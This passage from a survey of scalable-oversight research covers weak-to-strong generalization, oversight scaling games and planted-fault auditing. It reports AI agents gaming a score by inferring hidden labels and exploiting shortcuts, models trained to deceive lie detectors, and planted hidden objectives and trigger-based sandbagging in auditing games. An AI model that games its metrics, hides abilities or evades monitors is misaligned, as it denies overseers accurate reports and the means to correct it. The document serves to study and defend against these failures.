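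3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its test score is the ceiling, meant to represent everything the large model knows about the task.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points in the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same three runs and formula.

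The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. On a 1,000-question test, chance can easily move a score about three points either way. The last column below shows how an error of that size in the student's score changes the PGR.

| Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if the student's score is off by three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 60 | 61 | 62 | 0.5 | −1 to 2 |

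With a two-point gap, the same student could appear to have recovered twice the gap or to have fallen well below its supervisor. A PGR therefore means little without the three scores and the size of the test.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task. For the first, they converted 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense into yes-or-no questions. In the second, the models had to find the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, using the data that ChatGPT's reward models were trained on.

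| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% with the largest students | Training the student partly on its own answers |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the conversations |

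Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the results were weakest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and didn't train a chatbot against them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could exploit the reward models' remaining errors.

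The improvement on language tasks came from changing the training target. The student no longer trained on the weak label alone but on a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own answer

The researchers rounded the student's answer to 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes" and raised α during training, to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student's answer rounds to 0, the target at α = 0.75 is 0.25 · 0.7 + 0.75 · 0 = 0.175, so training now strengthens the student's "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

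The method used a little outside knowledge. The researchers had balanced the datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to count exactly half of the student's answers as "yes". This made a clear difference in only a few settings, but a supervisor facing a new task may not know the right proportion of "yes" answers. The method also did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

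In chess, plain training worked less well the further the student was ahead of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore had the small model train a somewhat larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This helped the largest students most, but it brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

### Errors that a student can copy

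The analogy may make weak supervision look better than it would be with human supervisors. Models trained on human writing will probably become very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The large models in this experiment were not comparably trained to predict the mistakes of small models. Larger students copied their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students.

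Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this concern by making it trivial for the student to copy the supervisor. They added to every question a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the method that mixes in the student's own answers.

They also compared sets of labels with the same number of errors but different patterns. When the errors were random, students were much more accurate than their labels, because there was no pattern of mistakes to learn. When a student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, it improved little on them. Human errors are not random. The programmers hired by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, for example, tended to approve programs that passed a few simple tests. A student could learn that habit as easily as the intended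 task, and an experiment with a small model as supervisor can't show how often this would happen with people.

The student also starts to copy the supervisor's errors as training goes on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling. But finding the peak required the correct answers, so Burns and colleagues don't count this as a valid method.

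Their other main concern is that the pretraining data already contains human-level answers. The large models had almost certainly read simple science questions like those in the tests, together with their answers. No comparable text will exist for knowledge that no person has, so that knowledge may be harder to draw out.

An experiment in image recognition tested whether weak supervision works when students have learned from images without any labels. The supervisor, an older image model called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% and a stronger one 64.2%. Weak supervision can therefore work without labelled examples in pretraining, but the test involved no superhuman knowledge, since people can easily recognize these objects.

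### What the ratio leaves out

The two image students also show that the model with the higher PGR can be the less accurate one. The first had a ceiling of 63.7% and a PGR of 0.58. The stronger student had a ceiling of 74.9% and a PGR of only 0.42, but it classified more images correctly. PGR measures how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling is closed by training on the supervisor's labels. Someone who relies on the answers will care more about how many are wrong, so both PGR and accuracy are worth reporting.

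The formula also omits what the student could do before training. Some of the chess students with very weak supervisors ended up doing worse than the same model did when simply asked for a move. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 72 before training and 70 after it has a PGR of 0.5, even though the training made it worse. Experiments can avoid this problem by reporting the student's starting score. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the students started below their supervisors and overtook them after training on the supervisors' labels, so the training had helped.

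The ceiling is also not a true upper limit, because the weak supervisor in the same study got some questions right that the ceiling model got wrong. A student that combined what both models knew could beat the ceiling, with a PGR above 1. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two had answered correctly. Students did better on the questions that only the ceiling model had got right than on those that only the supervisor had. This showed, as a single PGR would not have, that weak supervision mostly drew out what the strong model already knew and made less use of what only the supervisor knew.

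Experiments can also measure a student's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration matters to an overseer who can check only a few answers, because a student that is sure of every answer gives no indication of which ones to check. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on a student's accuracy and calibration. The main limits are a supervisor that is inaccurate or poorly calibrated and training too long on its labels.

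### Harder conditions in later studies

Supervisors in the original experiments labelled questions much like those they had trained on, but people overseeing a superhuman system would probably have to judge cases unlike any they had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests this by training the supervisor on one kind of data and having it label another. In 11 of 19 tests with different kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. This seriously qualifies the 2023 finding that students almost always improve on their supervisors.

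The size of the gap between the two models also matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised another of the same size than when the supervisor had 1.5 billion parameters. Larger students also gained more than smaller ones, so a more capable student may partly make up for a poor supervisor. The 2023 experiments showed the same pattern on language tasks but not in chess.

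More data will not necessarily help. As Burns and colleagues pointed out, a student with unlimited data and no other guidance should end up reproducing its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a mathematical model of the problem, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer. The paper also describes an alternative procedure that has better theoretical properties but is impractical. Theoretical results like these depend on their assumptions about the supervisor's errors.

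In some experiments described as weak-to-strong, the supervision draws on the correct answers. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter base model wrote improved solutions that raised a stronger model's average score by 12.3%, but it wrote them with the help of critiques that used the correct answers. The result may be useful for training, but it isn't evidence that a supervisor without the answers could do the same.

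### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods of weak supervision. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The main task, predicting which of two chat responses people preferred, resembled the reward modelling task that had produced poor results in 2023.

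Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own computing environment and able to share findings and code with the others. The researchers had removed the correct labels from these environments, so the agents sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five more days, or 800 hours of work across all nine, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

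The AI agents had several advantages over the human researchers. The people were adapting published methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones, started with the people's code and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Still, they made far more progress than a little extra tuning would probably produce. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction also helped. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

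Several of the agents' methods relied more on information already in the strong model. One, with a PGR of 0.78, compared the weak labels with the strong model's own preferences before training. It estimated how likely each label was to be wrong and trained the student on corrected probabilities. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the patterns in the strong model's internal representation of the data.

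The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding tasks not used in the search. The models had to judge whether solutions were correct, and the researchers could adjust a method's settings but not its components. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. This second method depended heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

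Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's shorter account describes it as the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The technical account describes it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. If that is right, the experiment gives no evidence about how the 0.97 method would perform in production.

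Another limitation is that the researchers obtained Sonnet 4's preferences by forcing it to choose between two responses in a single token. These preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that letting the model reason first might have worked better. A null result from one method and one simple way of questioning the model is little evidence about weak supervision in general, though it fits the researchers' observation that the agents' ideas often exploit features of the particular models and data they worked on.

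### PGR as a target for optimisation

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and chose that answer. On the coding tasks, agents ran the programs on tests to see which ones worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Other agents inferred hidden labels from small changes in the score between submissions. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the environment was patched.

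Running a program to check it counted as cheating in this experiment because the experiment was about tasks where nobody has such a check. PGR depends only on three test scores, so it can be just as high when an agent finds a way around the weak labels as when the student learns from them. Such shortcuts also worked on the harder mathematics and code questions that the researchers had set aside for testing. Those questions shared the patterns that the agents were exploiting, so someone had to examine the methods to identify the shortcuts.

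Even when the data contain no shortcut, an agent can inflate its score by running a method many times and keeping the best result. Suppose a method's true score is 70, between a supervisor at 60 and a ceiling of 80, and chance makes each run vary by about 1.5 points. The best of 100 runs would typically score nearly 74, which raises the PGR from 0.5 to about 0.69. Some agents did something similar by trying many random starting points and keeping the best. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set more like a practice set. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

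Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of their language datasets out of that process. The later study ran a comparable test only after the agents had finished. Its figure of 0.47 on code is therefore better evidence of how generally useful the best method is than its 0.97 on chat. The 0.94 on mathematics makes it unlikely that the original gain was only an artefact of selection. The agents seem to have found a real improvement whose size depends on the task and perhaps also on the models.

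PGR can still be a reasonable target if the final figure is measured on tasks and models not used in the search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and new ones afterwards. Anthropic has since followed a similar rule with automated researchers working on safety benchmarks, excluding some benchmarks from the score the agents optimise.

### No ceiling without correct answers

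Calculating PGR in the usual way requires correct answers for training the small model that becomes the supervisor, training the ceiling model, and scoring all three models. Burns and colleagues used these answers only to study the method. On tasks without an answer key, people could still train a superhuman system on their own flawed labels, but they could not calculate how much of its ability they had drawn out, or even tell whether it had improved on their judgement. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise warns that weak-to-strong generalization is hard to verify when humans don't know the right answers.

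The automated researchers relied on an answer key to find their best method, which limits what they could do next. Anthropic chose weak supervision for them partly because its results can be scored objectively, and hopes that better methods will eventually help train models to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. No answer key exists for a good research plan, so the agents' way of finding the best method would not work for that task.

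Researchers can measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor without having the correct answers, but a disagreement may be a correction or a new mistake. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with it on 20% of the questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, for some numerical predictions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. The proof requires assumptions about the models that would be hard to confirm on a task without an answer key.

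Burns and colleagues suggest also checking whether the student is consistent, for instance when the same question is reworded. As in the sandwiching experiments, this check would miss any mistake the model makes every time, including one it learned from its supervisor. Another approach is to train only on tasks easy enough for people to label reliably and hope that the student generalizes to harder ones. Testing whether it does would still require correct answers to the harder tasks.

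## Studies of how oversight changes as the capability gap widens

The automated researchers achieved a PGR of 0.97 with a student eight times the size of its supervisor. This result doesn't show whether the method would still work if the student were a hundred times larger. Most oversight experiments don't show how a method performs at other capability gaps, because they test one overseer with one model. A scaling study repeats the experiment with stronger models, stronger overseers or both. Its main result is a slope, the amount the score changes with each step in capability.

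How oversight changes as the capability gap widens is hard to predict, because stronger models can write better critiques but can also produce outputs that are harder to criticise.

### Which score to track

The choice of score can affect whether a slope looks good. In this example with made-up numbers, a person who scores 55% alone gets help from four increasingly capable models.

| Model alone | Person with the model | Advantage over deference | Net share of the model's errors removed |
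|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | +12 points | 30% |
| 72% | 79% | +7 points | 25% |
| 84% | 86% | +2 points | 12.5% |
| 94% | 93% | −1 point | None |

Aided accuracy rises by 21 points while the advantage over deference disappears. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a model that is right 94% of the time leaves only six points to gain. To account for this, the last column divides the advantage by the model's error rate. This ratio also falls, so the person is getting worse at correcting the errors that remain.

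### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and three colleagues at MIT measured separate slopes for the overseer and the model it supervises. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a typically more capable model that tries to thwart it. Language models played both roles. The researchers used 14, though not every model played every game, and recorded how often each overseer beat each opponent.

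They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's,

*p*(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the gap is zero and 24% of the time when it is 200 points. At 400 points, the exponent is 1, so the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At 800 points, the chance is 1%.

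These are gaps in skill at one particular game. As a measure of general ability, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected the game rating to stay flat while a model was too weak to play, rise in a straight line over a middle range, and level off once more ability no longer helped. In the middle range,

game rating = lowest game rating + α · (general rating − general rating at which the rise begins)

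where α is the slope. They first tried this on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, and the ratings did level off once models had found the strategy. For the other games, they used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose between a plain line and one with flat ends.

The slopes determine how much an advantage in general ability matters in a game. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. If the opponent's slope is 0.5, a 400-point advantage in general ability puts it 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If the opponent's slope is zero, the overseer still wins half the time.

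| Overseer's task | Opponent's rating as ability grows | Overseer's rating as ability grows | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden culprit in a party game | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Judge a debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Find hidden behaviour in code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

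The debate figure of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses wins half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins.

The role-play has the lowest estimate, even though the opponent gained little from greater ability, because the opponent was far ahead from the start. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added ability than the opponent does.

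The steep slope in the code game reflects stronger models' better programming more than better concealment. An opponent had to write a program that worked but misbehaved on one chosen input, and weaker models often failed to produce one at all. Among the programs that met both conditions, those by stronger models were no harder to detect.

### Supervising in smaller steps

If a 400-point gap is too wide, developers might cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

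The calculation by Engels and colleagues shows when this helps. Take a general gap of 800 points and let both slopes be 1. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that an overseer is 400 points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability. If developers divide the gap into *n* equal steps,

*p*(all steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − 400)/400))]^*n*

The last column below repeats the calculation for a game that favours neither side, by removing the 400-point advantage.

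| Steps | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed | Same, without the overseer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% | Under 0.001% |

Using smaller steps makes each one more likely to succeed but adds more chances to fail. In the game that favours overseers, four steps are best, and twenty are about as bad as one. In the even game, one step is best, and the paper proves this for a gap of any size when both slopes are 1. It also proves that when the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability.

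Engels and colleagues then applied the method to the lines fitted to their four games. The success rates at a 400-point gap are already based on the best number of steps. That number grows with the gap in the party game, debate and role-play. In the code game, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best beyond it. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened, even with the best number of steps.

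Developers might also have to repeat the whole process. If each run has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that every run succeeds drops below half by the seventh.

The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports an actual chain, in which each model trained the next on chess data. The chain ran from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, and a learned filter selected which of the weaker model's labels to trust. The largest model scored 48.2 after this chain, compared with 44.1 when the smallest model supervised it directly. Without the filter, it scored 39.1 with the chain and 38.1 with direct supervision. Smaller steps therefore helped when teachers made mistakes, but the experiment did not include students that tried to get past their overseers.

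### Training with lie detectors on larger models

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when oversight shapes a model during training, which a game between finished models doesn't show. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to decide which answers needed a more careful reviewer. Training produced either honest models or models that lied undetected, depending on the detector's accuracy, how much the model explored during training and how closely training held it to its starting behaviour. They found no clear trend with model size, but their largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

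*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to five Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. Each question in the data had one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

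The researchers trained the detector, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity, on answers labelled truthful or deceptive. During the preference labelling, flagged answers went to an expensive reviewer who preferred the truth, and the rest went to a cheap reviewer who preferred lies. The researchers simulated both reviewers with fixed scores: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a flagged lie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lie would be preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 12% of the time if the detector flagged it. The researchers used the resulting preferences to train a reward model, which they then used to train the language model. An adjustable penalty kept models of every size about equally close to their starting behaviour.

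The main score was the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive and escaped detection. When the detector caught 99% of the lies during labelling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was robust at detection rates of 80% and above, but at lower rates it depended on a single training run of the 405-billion-parameter model. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend at detection rates of 90% and 99%, and no significant trend at 70% or below.

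Detectors tended to become more accurate as models grew, but the researchers adjusted each one to catch the same share of lies during labelling, so at that stage greater accuracy mainly meant fewer false alarms. At detection rates of 80% and below, larger reward models learned the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies more accurately, which encouraged deception. But larger language models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the researchers could not tell which of these two influences had the larger effect on the final model. A developer with an excellent detector could therefore still get a deceptive model if the model was already deceptive before reinforcement learning.

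The detector also needs training examples that resemble the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest Qwen answers when trained on matching data, and 43% to 67% when trained on a different dataset. For Llama models, the rate rose from 0.3% to between 3.7% and 14%. The method is meant to spare expensive reviewers most of the work, but at the higher Qwen rates it would send them around half of the honest answers.

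The capability gap in this study also widened less than the range of model sizes suggests. The simulated reviewers behaved the same way whichever model they judged, so a larger model could not tell a lie too clever for the expensive reviewer. Every lie also contradicted information that an attentive reader could find in the conversation. The results are good evidence that this kind of detection can improve with model size, but they don't show whether the people reviewing flagged answers could still judge them correctly as models become more capable.

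### Overseers that share the model's mistakes

When one model supervises another, a more accurate overseer can let more errors through than a less accurate one if it tends to make the same mistakes as the supervised model. Suppose the supervised model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. An overseer that is 70% accurate, with errors unrelated to the model's, also gets about three of those ten wrong. An overseer that is 85% accurate but shares many of the model's mistakes might get six of them wrong.

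In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this kind of overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard measure of similarity removes this chance agreement:

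similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability that each model assigns to every option.

They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The pattern held across the subject categories of both benchmarks, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of it.

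Nine model judges also gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's answers as correct, although the two models had scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. In weak-to-strong training, student models gained less when they and their supervisors made similar mistakes. These results are correlational because nobody knows how to make a model's errors less similar to another model's without also changing its ability.

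*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) independently found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. The link with accuracy also appears in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses. These judges averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models averaged 66% accuracy, with an average error correlation of 0.20.

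Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error rate matches that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. For the three frontier models, this is 3/(1 + 2 · 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding the five smaller models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent evidence did not guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three frontier models.

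Errors in the answer key may account for some of the correlation. When the key is wrong about a pair, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This matters more for accurate judges, because they make fewer errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the smaller models, but that result may not hold for judges that disagree with the key on only 8% of pairs.

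### What the fitted lines assume

Fitting a line between general ability and success at oversight treats ability as a single quantity. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general intelligence. Even a direct measure of skill at the task can fail to predict whether oversight will help. Elasky and colleagues studied debates on programming problems in which one debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and another solved 8.7 points more than its own judge, but debate clearly helped only the first judge.

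The lines also depend on knowing who won each game. Automatic tests checked whether the hidden behaviour worked in the code game, but in the role-play a third language model narrated the events and decided whether the AI had escaped, so that result depends on the model's judgement. The researchers also had to instruct the models to deceive, because they could not train many of the proprietary ones to do so. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

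Extrapolation is the weakest part of the estimates. The 14 models, tested in early 2025, had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so all four success rates at a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The estimates also assume that neither side's skill levels off. They would be too pessimistic if the supervised model's skill reached a limit first, and too optimistic if the overseer's did.

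A trend measured on small models can miss a problem that grows slowly at first. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives a mathematical argument for this, using the effort needed to keep a model within a fixed safety target. Suppose, as an illustration, that this effort has two parts:

effort = 100 · *N*^0.5 + *N*^1.5

where *N* is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. Going from *N* = 1 to *N* = 10 multiplies the effort by 3.4, so it grows more slowly than the model. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 17, because the second part has taken over. A researcher who tested only the smaller models would conclude that safety was becoming relatively cheaper.

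According to Canale, most published comparisons of safety across model sizes cover only two to five sizes within one family of models. His pilot used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, while that needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew roughly as the square root of size. But in both cases, growth was steeper among the larger models, approaching direct proportion to size. For sycophancy, the data were insufficient to determine whether the computation needed grew more slowly than model size.

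## Tests that use deliberately planted faults

Making an answer key usually requires someone who can solve the task, but experimenters can do without such a person if they plant a fault themselves and ask an overseer to find it. For example, a programmer who changes one line of a working program so that it fails on a few rare inputs knows about a bug that a more skilled colleague might not find in a week. A planted fault can therefore be too hard for any expert to find unaided, as future faults may be. Researchers have planted both errors in single outputs, such as summaries and programs, and hidden behaviours in whole models.

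### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of planted faults that the overseer finds. An overseer can reach 100% by flagging everything, so a useful test also includes sound items and measures the share of them that the overseer flags (the false alarm rate). Effort also matters, and studies measure it in minutes, person-hours or the amount of text an AI auditor may write.

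Whether a warning deserves belief also depends on how common faults are. If a share *p* of models is faulty, and an auditor has detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, then

share of warnings that are correct = *p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

If *d* is 90% and *f* is 10%, 90% of warnings are correct in a test where half the models are faulty, but only about 8% are correct where one model in a hundred is faulty.

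False alarms are harder to count than detections, because experimenters know which faults they planted but not which others were already there. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) illustrates the problem with faults that nobody planted. It had AI models look for mistakes in tests used to grade AI agents, and compared their findings with experts' corrections. One reference solution dropped two samples without being instructed to. All five models noticed this but the experts did not, so the finding counted against the models' rate of agreement with the experts.

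### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked labelers to list the flaws in summaries of short texts. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including a set in which they deliberately planted a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. For half of their tasks, the labelers also saw eight model-written critiques that they could use, edit or ignore.

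Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with this help and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Labelers with help also reported about 50% more flaws overall, but they might have been accepting whatever the model suggested. To check this, the people who had written the misleading summaries reviewed the labelers' criticisms of them. They judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't. The help seems to have revealed real flaws without making labelers noticeably more credulous. Even with help, labelers missed more than half the planted flaws in a task that takes a person around ten minutes at most.

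Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can explain the flaws it recognises. They measured three abilities by the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- Producing: the model writes one answer.
- Recognising: the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- Explaining: the model writes two answers and a critique of each, people judge how serious the valid criticisms are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious ones.

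If a model gets better answers by recognising poor ones than by explaining what is wrong with them, it has information about its flaws that doesn't reach the overseer. Recognising worked better for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but explaining worked better for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap didn't shrink in larger models, although they were better at criticising their own work. The gap may not be entirely knowledge that the model fails to put into words, since a model could recognise a poor answer by its style without knowing what was wrong with it.

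Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried critiques on code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT on this material, keeping some of the bugs for testing. They also tested it on natural bugs that raters had found earlier in ChatGPT's code.

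Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program. They caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The natural bugs favoured people somewhat, because a person had already caught each one.

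The critics also invented bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.5 and criticises five. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so the shorter critique wins. With λ at 0.3, they are 2.6 and 3.0, and the longer one wins. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

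On natural bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than those by unaided people. Reviewers working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between comprehensiveness and avoiding such complaints than the model alone did at any setting of λ. They contributed mainly by deleting bad suggestions, which is easier than finding a bug.

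Researchers have since used critics in debate experiments, where training a critic to win can lead it to invent faults. They have also begun to plant faults in models themselves, and these faults may not be evident from any single output.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and another team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. In an influential 2025 game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But the game included no sound models made to look suspicious, so it revealed little about false alarms.

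The UK AI Security Institute used planted faults in a game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. One, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its trigger was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The triggers let the experimenters prove that the two models still had the abilities they were concealing. The other three models didn't sandbag, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores.

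The auditors did badly. After 160 person-hours, they suspected all three sound models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity would have done somewhat better, but the double negatives also triggered these classifiers, which the auditors didn't trust.

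In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test was enough to restore Cedar's full performance, and the auditors correctly identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but later analysis showed it would have worked. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was. This matters less to a developer who only wants to remove sandbagging than to an auditor who has to say which models were doing it.

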